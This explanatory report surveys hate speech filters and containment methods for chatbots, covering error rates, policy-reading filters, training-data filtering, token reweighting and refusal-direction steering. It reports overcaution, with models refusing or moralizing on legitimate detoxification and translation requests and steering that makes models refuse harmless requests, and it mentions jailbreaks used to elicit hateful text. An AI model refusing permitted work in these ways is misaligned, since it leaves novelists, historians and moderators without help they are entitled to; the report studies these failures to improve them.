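The base rate can also change which filter is best. In Hu's tests, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27% of harmless texts and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block and half of all texts are harmful, Gemma's errors do less than half as much harm as those of gpt-4.1-mini. If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, Gemma's errors do more than four times as much. Hu's texts covered many kinds of harm and included harmless requests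 designed to look dangerous, so neither model would flag this much ordinary conversation. But a company that chose a filter by its accuracy on a balanced test could easily pick the wrong one.

### Adding a second filter

A company can reduce wrongful blocks by running a second filter on the replies the first one flags and blocking only those that both flag. In the example with the looser threshold, the first filter flags 10,940 replies. Suppose the second also flags 95% of the inciting replies among them and 10% of the rest.

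| | Inciting replies | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first filter | 950 | 9,990 |
| Confirmed by the second | About 903 | 999 |

The second filter lets through about 47 inciting replies that the first had caught, but it prevents 8,991 wrongful blocks, roughly 190 for each inciting reply let through. Nearly half of the remaining blocks are correct, compared with fewer than one in ten before. The second filter can't recover the 50 inciting replies that the first one missed, so the first needs a fairly low threshold. Unlike these two filters, the layers described at the start could each stop a reply on their own, so extra layers added wrongful blocks.

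The second filter processes only about 1% of replies, so it can be slower and more expensive than the first. It might be a large model that receives the written policy along with the reply. Tonneau and colleagues recommend human reviewers for this second stage on social networks. Human review would rarely work for a chatbot, whose users expect an answer within seconds and may not want strangers to read their conversations.

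The calculation assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently, so that the second filter's error rates are the same on replies the first has flagged as on replies in general. This assumption is optimistic, as it was in the earlier example of three layers. If the second filter confirmed 60% of the wrongly flagged replies instead of 10%, 5,994 wrongful blocks would remain. A company should therefore measure the second filter's error rates on replies that the first has flagged.

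### Filters and machine-written hatred

Developers have mostly trained hate speech filters on text written by people, which may differ from what a chatbot writes. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters also work on the output of language models. They gave six models three negative and three positive or neutral prompts about each of 34 identity groups. They used each prompt on its own and inside each of two jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's restraint. Three specialists labelled the 11,016 resulting texts. Removing refusals and similar non-answers left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

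The table shows how eight filters performed. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Filter | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Google Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
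| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

The filters did better on machine-written text than on human-written text, but most did much worse on GPT-4's output than on GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues conclude that filters become less effective on text from newer models. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since it rests on one pair of models and the score of one filter, TweetHate, barely fell.

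Swearing explains at least part of the drop. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. The lower score reflects many wrongful blocks, which could also affect novelists whose characters swear.

High scores on this test also don't guarantee good results in use. OpenAI's filter had a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.896 on a set in which 46% of the texts were hateful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless texts. At the same rates, it would catch 896 of the 1,000 inciting replies in the earlier example and wrongly block about 186,000 others. The real number of wrongly blocked replies would be far smaller, because every text in the test was about an identity group and most of what chatbots write is not. The 19% rate is more realistic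 for users whose work is about such groups.

Shen and colleagues also removed words one at a time to find which affected the scores most. Seven words were among the top 15 for all three filters they examined: four names for groups, and "weak", "confused" and "lack". Trained filters evidently still depend quite heavily on individual words. The overlap also makes it less likely that two filters' mistakes would be independent. People who deliberately reword hateful text can get much of it past these filters.

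### Repeating the test in 2026

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment and largely confirmed the results for the filters. OpenAI's newer moderation filter had an F1 score of 0.838 on the original texts, the same as the older filter when they retested it. They used GPT-5-mini to label their new texts. It had agreed with the human labels on 86% of the original texts and mostly disagreed by calling harmless texts hateful, so the new labels are less reliable than the human ones.

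The models had changed more than the filters. With the same jailbreaks, GPT-4 no longer produced any hateful text, and neither did GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. Mistral's small 7B model produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. The researchers used only two old jailbreaks, so the results don't show that the OpenAI models are incapable of producing hateful text.

Still, the less often a model produces incitement, the harder its filter is to justify. If only 100 of the million replies were inciting, a filter with the same error rates would catch 95 of them and wrongly block 9,999 others. That is about 105 replies wrongly blocked for each inciting one caught, ten times as many as before. A company that improves its model should therefore reconsider its threshold, and probably raise it.

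The repeat also showed how much results can depend on the threshold. Shen and colleagues had not published their thresholds, so Becker and colleagues chose those that gave the best overall F1 score. For some filters, including OpenAI's newer one, the score fell quickly as the threshold moved away from the best value. Thresholds that were best overall could also work very badly for one subject. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, and all but one of the other filters also raised many false alarms on this subject. The problem did not appear at the original thresholds.

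### Seven systems and the same sentences

If two companies enforced the same policy with different filters, their users could face different limits. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. The systems were the moderation filters of OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective.

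The researchers built 958,500 hateful sentences from interchangeable parts. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most also ended with a weak or strong incitement or a specific call to action. Because the researchers changed one part at a time, they could tell which part changed a score. They added about 319,000 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones to look for false alarms.

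Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's filter. The spread of scores differed even more, with the middle half falling within a range of 0.014 for Mistral's filter and 0.747 for OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes interpret a wide spread as inconsistency, but it could also be a strength. The sentences ran from mild generalisations about some members of a group to calls for violence against all of them, and a filter that distinguishes between these should give them different scores.

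The researchers also worked out the thresholds from the systems' decisions. OpenAI's filter appeared to flag sentences scoring above about 0.40, and Mistral's those above 0.629. If both filters were calibrated, the formula would imply that OpenAI considered a miss 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful block, and that Mistral considered a wrongful block 1.7 times as bad as a miss. But Mistral's higher threshold did little to make its filter lenient, because the filter gave almost every hateful sentence a score far above it. A published threshold is therefore of little use to outsiders unless they also know how the filter assigns scores.

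The positive sentences are more relevant to wrongful blocks. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's filter and Perspective averaged around 0.1. The systems disagreed most about praise for "alt-right members", which Mistral's filter scored at 0.957 on average and GPT-4o at 0.000. They also disagreed widely about sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur. For slurs against Black people, scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's filter.

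There are good arguments both for a filter that reacts to slurs regardless of context and for one that gives more weight to the tone of the whole sentence. Someone who uses a slur in a compliment may well intend to insult, but the first filter will probably also block a historian's translation or a villain's monologue that contains the slur. The second is more likely to pass these texts, but also contempt disguised as praise.

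The study shows how much the systems disagree, but not which of them is right, because the researchers did not compare the scores with human judgments. They have since begun that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The short, templated test sentences also lack the context that a novel or a history lesson would provide. And the general-purpose models received no definition of hate speech, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of the term. A company could reduce that part of the disagreement by giving the filter its written policy.

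## Filters that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier learns only from texts that people have labelled. It never receives the policy it enforces. If a company later decides to allow translations of historical propaganda, its staff have to relabel examples, find new ones and retrain the classifier.

A policy-reading filter is a language model that receives the policy with each text. Developers have trained it to identify which clauses apply and to give a verdict. To allow the translations, the company adds a sentence to the policy.

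### What goes in and what comes out

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight filter of this kind, in two sizes. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words such as "generally" and suggests stating which rule prevails when two conflict.

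The filter can return the number of the rule that a text broke and a brief reason, so the company could tell a user why it blocked a reply. The filter can also label what a text contains separately from what the user wants, as in the guide's sample policy on spam. This would help the forum moderator, whose request contains an abusive comment but doesn't ask for one.

A policy has limited room for exceptions. Early testing suggested that the filter works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, although it can handle about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same input makes the filter slightly but noticeably less accurate.

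### A narrow and a broad policy

Two invented policies show what difference the text can make. The narrow one has two rules:

- N1: Block text that advocates hatred of a group and urges discrimination, hostility or violence against it.
- N2: Do not apply N1 to a character's words in a story, or to a faithful translation of a document the user has supplied.

The broad policy has one:

- B1: Block text that demeans people for a protected characteristic, whatever its purpose.

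A filter that applied them correctly would reach these verdicts:

| Reply | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Villain explains his hatred | Passes, because N1 does not apply | Blocks under B1 |
| Villain also urges an attack, within a scene | Passes under N2 | Blocks under B1 |
| Translation of a pamphlet the historian pasted in | Passes under N2 | Blocks under B1 |
| Translation of a pamphlet the historian only named | Blocks under N1 if it urges action | Blocks under B1 |

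With the conventional filter in the earlier example, the company could release the monologue and the translation only by raising the threshold for everything, which risked releasing a less blatant leaflet too. The written exception allows the monologue and the translation without changing the rule on leaflets, which is probably the largest gain for freedom of expression. Citing the clause also helps, because a historian who learns that the translation was blocked under N1 can paste in the original and try again.

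The filter needs the conversation as well as the reply to apply N2, and an agitator can paste in a pamphlet as easily as a historian can. But a publisher's writing tool and a school's homework app could use the same filter with different policies. A filter that doesn't read a written policy would have to be trained separately for each.

### Why adding the policy is not enough

A general-purpose model may keep applying its own idea of hate speech even when given a written policy. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether to remove each of 500 tweets. They then asked again with a narrow policy, which called for removing only explicit dehumanization based on protected characteristics, or a broad one, which called for removing slurs and derogatory or offensive language regardless of intent.

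The narrow policy reversed 51% of Llama's decisions to remove a tweet and 73% of Mistral's. The broad policy reversed 48% of Llama's decisions to allow a tweet and 58% of Mistral's. The models were usually confident in the decisions they kept.

These figures probably overstate the resistance, because the measure appears to count every unchanged verdict as a failure. A tweet that explicitly dehumanizes a group should be removed even under the narrow policy, and a harmless tweet should stay up even under the broad one. The sample included 150 tweets labelled as hate speech and 150 that were neither hateful nor offensive, so a fair number of the unchanged verdicts may have been right.

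### Training on policies that change

Developers try to overcome this resistance by training a filter on the same text under different policies. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call their version contradictory example training. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, describe a more elaborate procedure for a filter that handles text and images:

1. They start with content that already has a label under a default policy.
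2. They present the policy in many forms: complete, cut down to a few rules or one, reworded, or with different numbering. This stops the filter from relying on a rule's title or position.
3. They edit the rules by widening or narrowing them, adding exemptions, or changing what evidence of intent they require, and work out the correct label again. A villain's monologue that broke a rule on hatred, for example, would become acceptable once the rule exempted fiction.
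4. They train the filter to imitate correct answers, over a million of which include reasoning that checks the rules one by one.
5. They use reinforcement learning. The filter produces several answers to the same case, and each answer earns 0.8 for the right verdict and 0.2 for the right rule. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

An answer with the right verdict but the wrong rule still gets a reward of 0.8. That is sensible if the company mainly wants the right content blocked, but less so if users are supposed to rely on the cited rule. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also rewards both the verdict and the category, and draws on 19 sets of categories with 167 policies in total.

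Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 cases. In half of them, the active policy changed the correct verdict. The table compares SingGuard's slower, reasoning mode with a general-purpose model.

| Default policy → active policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Violation → violation | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Acceptable → acceptable | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Violation → acceptable | 73.8% | 72.2% |
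| Acceptable → violation | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

All of the improvement came from catching more violations. When the active policy was more lenient than the default, SingGuard did no better than the general-purpose model and got 28% of cases wrong. These cases matter most to the novelist and the historian, who depend on the filter to respect an exemption. The test covered many kinds of harm, so the error rate for hatred could be different.

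### Exceptions, conditions and new concepts

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%.

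In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) set a similar task with 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot. The filter had to name exactly the rules that each conversation broke. The conversations covered ten subjects, including discrimination, and one scenario involved educational narration that represented extremist rhetoric without endorsing it.

The test has three levels. At the lowest, policies average 16 rules, and the filter can judge each rule by itself. The middle level adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter, bringing the average to 29 rules. At the highest level, policies average 33 rules and are rewritten in terms of invented concepts, which the filter has to learn from the text. The table gives the share of cases in which each system named every broken rule and no others.

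| System, given the whole policy | Single rules | Dependent rules | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% |
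| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The scores understate how well the best models judge individual rules. A filter that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's results are close to that, so the longer list may explain most of its fall between the first two levels. The longer list can't explain gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, because a filter that judged each rule correctly about 94% of the time would fall only from 37% to 17%.

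Zhang and colleagues also tested five configurable filters on one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already worked out.

| Filter, given one rule at a time | Single rules | Dependent rules | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
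| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard improved greatly on rules that depend on other rules, so its main difficulty seems to be combining rules. A company could get some of this improvement by keeping its hatred policy short and stating each exception next to the rule it modifies.

A company that only needs to decide whether to block a reply doesn't need a list of every rule the reply breaks. But a long policy makes the filter more likely to block acceptable replies, because one false match is enough. If each of 16 rules had a 1% chance of wrongly matching an acceptable reply, independently of the others, the filter would block about 15% of such replies. Some systems therefore select material for each case. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) retrieves passages from a hate speech policy, and *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a library of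 past decisions that staff can edit when the policy changes.

GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, as if the chatbot endorsed it. A filter with this fault could block a villain's speech in a novel or a historian's quotation from a pamphlet, even though the policy allowed both. When judging whether an exception applied, models often made the opposite mistake. They relied on one phrase that seemed to fit and overlooked evidence that the exception did not apply. A filter with this second fault might allow a manifesto because the request included the words "for my novel".

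GPT-5.5 also declined to judge 7.9% of the cases. The scores leave these out, and a company using the model as a filter would need a rule for them. Other models chose the answers counted as correct by majority vote, and experts agreed with over 90% of the ones they reviewed, so even a perfect filter might score below 100%. Developers have released stronger general-purpose models since the test, which would probably score higher.

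### Does the policy drive the verdict?

A cited clause helps a user only if the filter relied on it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this by taking texts that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy. A filter that follows the policy should then pass the text. The small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to apply custom policies, changed its verdict to safe in only 36%. Shuffling the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although their order should not have mattered.

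A filter that explains its reasoning may not act on it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a filter's verdict can contradict its reasoning. In under-enforcement, the filter identifies a harm in its reasoning but passes the text anyway. In over-enforcement, the filter blocks text that its reasoning supports allowing, so a historian could receive an explanation of why a translation is acceptable and still have it blocked.

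They trained their own filter on examples whose reasoning applied the policy correctly and supported the verdict. They also adjusted the parts of the network that produce the reasoning and the verdict to keep the two connected. For the larger version, the average consistency score on requests rose from 8.02 to 9.39, and the F1 score for detecting harm rose from 69.9% to 81.6%.

This is encouraging, but consistency is weaker evidence than the deletion test, because a filter can reach a verdict and then produce a justification that fits. Bai and colleagues worried about this with SingGuard, which gives a provisional verdict before it reasons. They left that first word out of the reinforcement learning update so that the later reasoning could overturn it more easily. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can also contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the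 policy it was given. A company should therefore run the deletion test on its own filter before it shows users a cited clause.

### Time and computing

Reasoning through a policy is slow. SingGuard took 7.28 seconds per case when it checked the rules one by one, which is a long delay for a chatbot that displays its reply as it writes. It took 0.43 seconds when it gave only a verdict. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the provisional verdict is uncertain, took 0.67 seconds. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for full reasoning and 72.0% for the verdict-only mode.

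Li, Zhao and Xiao's filter, LPG, shortens the reasoning. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps word by word. LPG instead passes its internal numerical state from one step to the next, ten times, and then writes a short verdict with the numbers of the broken rules. A version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of policy-based filtering and ran about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of the same size. But nobody can read the ten steps, so a user who appeals against a block would see which rule the filter applied but no reasoning to dispute. CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters, is also fast, taking under 0.2 seconds on a data-centre chip.

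OpenAI uses an internal model related to gpt-oss-safeguard, and in some recent launches this kind of safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total computing. To reduce that share, OpenAI first has small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant texts in areas such as biology and self-harm. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. For hatred, a policy-reading filter is therefore probably most useful as the second of two filters, where it can apply an exception for fiction or scholarship and release replies that an ordinary classifier has flagged.

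## Semantic containment: restraint built into the model

Semantic containment here means restraining which meanings a model produces, by changing the model or how it chooses words. A filter, even one that applies a written policy, checks text that already exists. When a filter blocks a reply, the company can keep the text and reconsider the decision. Under semantic containment, the model never produces the hateful reply, so nobody can compare it with what the user received instead.

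Developers can intervene when they choose the training data, when they turn the raw model into an assistant, when the model picks each word, and inside the network while it computes.

### Removing hateful text from the training data

Training data influences what a model writes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. Given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one model continued with a hostile stereotype and another with invented population figures. The paper recommends keeping such models from the public unless a filter is placed between them and users.

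Developers of modern models remove some unwanted text before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to specific harms for later. Such filters are crude. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that four of them flagged, although the sample was chosen to include many disputed cases.

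Better filters might not solve the problem, because removing harmful text can make a model behave worse. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web texts from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on different selections of them. They then gave every version the same further training, which included refusing harmful requests and ended with maths problems, and counted how often each complied with many kinds of harmful request.

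| Training data | Harmful requests met |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only texts scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of texts scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing, based on texts scored 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest texts did worst, probably because it had no harmful content to learn from. In one example, the rewriting turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The model still learns that lynchings happened, but it learns less about how people wrote about them at the time, which a historian might want to know.

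Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that timing also matters. With ordinary text generation, the safest raw models started with safe text, and the rewritten texts and refusals were added after 20% or 60% of the training. Using only safe text throughout again produced the least safe model. Because the two teams overlap and used the same kind of small model, this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

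Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share dimensions. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the model's representation of toxicity may overlap with unrelated concepts, in which case suppressing toxicity also damages them. More toxic examples should make the representation of toxicity more distinct.

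To test this, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestrained discussion. They then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations (explained below). The table shows the average toxicity of the models' continuations in one of two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
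|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic without steering but much easier to steer. Strong steering noticeably damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage and still left it less toxic on this test than the clean model under strong steering. The advantage shrank once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

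These models are tiny by current standards, so the best proportion for a commercial model could be very different. But other research points the same way. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data could durably keep a model from learning dangerous biology. It speculates that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. Hatred seems to fit this explanation, since a model that knows how people insult each other and what groups exist has most of what it needs to write a hateful leaflet.

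### Training on preferences, rules and reasoning

After the initial training, developers teach the model how to respond to requests. In the original form of preference training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

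The restraint then depends on the preferences of the people making the comparisons. If they consistently dislike posts such as the one about transgender athletes, the model may learn to avoid the subject even though the content policy allows it.

Rule-based training makes the standard more explicit. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) summarizes Constitutional AI as a method in which the model criticizes and revises its own replies according to written principles. Feedback from an AI then replaces human comparisons. Developers can also train a model to reason through the relevant policy before it replies, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. This resembles a policy-reading filter, except that the reasoning leads to a reply instead of a verdict. The reply may be a refusal, full help or, with safe-completion training,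 as much help as the policy allows.

Prompting and further training dominate the research that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. A recent variation is to train safety separately. The developers of Beam trained one copy of their raw model on the principles it should follow and another on general abilities, then trained the final model to learn from both.

How well later training works against hatred depends heavily on the data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DPO reduced toxicity only from 41.4 to 38.9 in the clean model, but from 49.5 to 27.5 in the model with 10% of its text from 4chan. This is a weak test of preference training because the comparisons came from a general collection that did not focus on hatred. GPT-4's improvement between the two HateBench experiments suggests that later training can achieve much more, although outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training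 rather than other safeguards.

Maini and colleagues argue that later training redirects a model's harmful abilities without erasing them. This is a weakness if the aim is to make hateful output impossible, but it also lets a model explain propaganda to a history class, which requires understanding the material.

### Reweighting words during generation

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which can be parts of words.) Reweighting changes these probabilities with the help of two other models, one trained on text without hatred and one trained on hateful text. For each word:

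1. Divide the probability that the anti-hate model gives the word by the probability that the pro-hate model gives it.
2. Multiply the main model's probability by this ratio.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the main model has written "The newcomers are" and is considering three words.

| Next word | Original probability | Ratio | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
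| "neighbours" | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| A dehumanizing insult | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "numerous" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 1.1, so dividing each by 1.1 gives the last column. The insult was as likely as "neighbours" and is now one eighth as likely, but it remains possible. A developer can strengthen the effect by raising the ratios to a power. Squaring them would reduce the insult's probability to about 0.01.

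The method comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which dealt with toxicity instead of hatred. They trained their two helper models on online comments that people had labelled. They squared the ratios and considered only words to which the main model already assigned a fairly high probability, which kept the text coherent.

Researchers gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, 10,000 harmless openings and had it continue each one 25 times. Using helper models to steer the output reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. The text became somewhat less predictable to a larger model, a rough sign of lower fluency, but human judges found it equally fluent. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train helper models that substantially reduced toxicity. A company could probably build a pair of helper models for a narrow definition of incitement, but it would have to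 keep one designed to produce incitement.

Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smallest GPT-2. No continuations of ordinary openings crossed their toxicity threshold, but 1.5% did when the openings came from a collection of implicit hate speech, which expresses prejudice without slurs. The true share may be higher, because the automated scorer can miss polite prejudice. Generation took about 2 seconds instead of 0.2. Running three models of the same size should take only about three times the computation, so part of the delay probably came from the implementation.

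Later methods try to reduce these costs:

- *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) takes into account where a sentence is likely to go, not just the next word. On GPT-2 Large it cut the measured probability of toxic output from 0.254 to 0.015 with only a small loss of fluency. The same model without steering scored 0.520 in the DExperts paper, so the two sets of results are not comparable.
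- *DSCD* (2025) uses layers inside the main model as the contrast, and reports an average advantage of nearly 12% over other methods.
- Maini and colleagues insert a warning marker into harmful training texts. During generation, their system drops the half of the candidate continuations that seem most likely to lead to the marker. Together with their changes to the training data, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%.

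A further problem is that good helper models are scarce in many languages other than English, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

### Shifting the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a direction associated with refusal, researchers average the activations for requests the model should refuse, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the direction, and adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes makes the model refuse more often. Li and colleagues used a related technique to push their models away from toxicity.

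*CausalDetox* (2026) reports that moderate steering lowered toxicity while fluency stayed stable, and that the text got worse only when the researchers steered the model strongly. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also warns that strong steering can cause repetition, and describes corrections that reduce the damage.

A lower toxicity score can be misleading. According to *CircuitSteer* (2026), two methods can reduce toxicity equally while one makes the model safer and the other makes it evasive or incoherent. The scoring instructions in CausalDetox count as toxic the opinion that women should obey their husbands because it is their natural role. Many people find that view objectionable, but it is lawful and some religious believers hold it. A company that chose its steering strength by such a score would restrain much more than incitement.

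*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests that treat the model as human, and of requests with missing information. The directions differed considerably, and some pairs were almost unrelated, whereas earlier research had suggested that a single direction controlled refusal.

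A company might hope to use the hate speech direction to make a model stricter only about hatred. The researchers tested each direction on 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They had chosen the requests so that each model refused half of each group before steering.

| Direction | Gemma: harmful / harmless refused | Llama: harmful / harmless refused | Qwen: harmful / harmless refused |
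|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Missing information | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Strong steering along the hate speech direction made the models refuse nearly everything. At lower strengths, refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusals. Some produced moral judgments, for instance, and others short expressions of confusion.

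Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to certain subjects or styles. This helps explain why different directions can have nearly the same effect. The three models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate the kinds of refusal better. Until someone shows that they do, adding a refusal direction looks like a poor way to enforce a narrow rule on incitement.

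### Translating and rewriting hatred

The historian's translation and the moderator's polite rewrite are hard cases for semantic containment because the model has to work with a hateful meaning without endorsing it. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the pamphlet's author did, and mentioning them, as the historian does. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that systems missing this distinction can suppress replies that quote hatred to oppose it.

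A model trained without hateful data can still try to translate period texts or help a moderator remove offensive language, but it could be worse at both. It needs to know the period's vocabulary to translate it, and to recognise offensive language to remove it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models trained on more 4chan data were better at detecting toxicity.

Later training can in principle handle both tasks, since the model sees the instruction as well as the text and can learn that translating a text does not mean endorsing it, but in practice models often get this wrong. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models, all older or fairly small, by asking them to remove the toxicity from hateful and offensive posts while preserving the meaning. Depending on the model and the collection of posts, between 3% and 32%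 of the replies were refusals or contained unrequested moralizing. Refused posts tended to be more toxic than average, so the models were least reliable on the posts a moderator would most need help with.

Developers can correct this fault with more specific training. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a small Llama model sometimes declined to translate toxic posts. After further training on translation, the model translated every example it had previously refused that annotators checked, in five languages.

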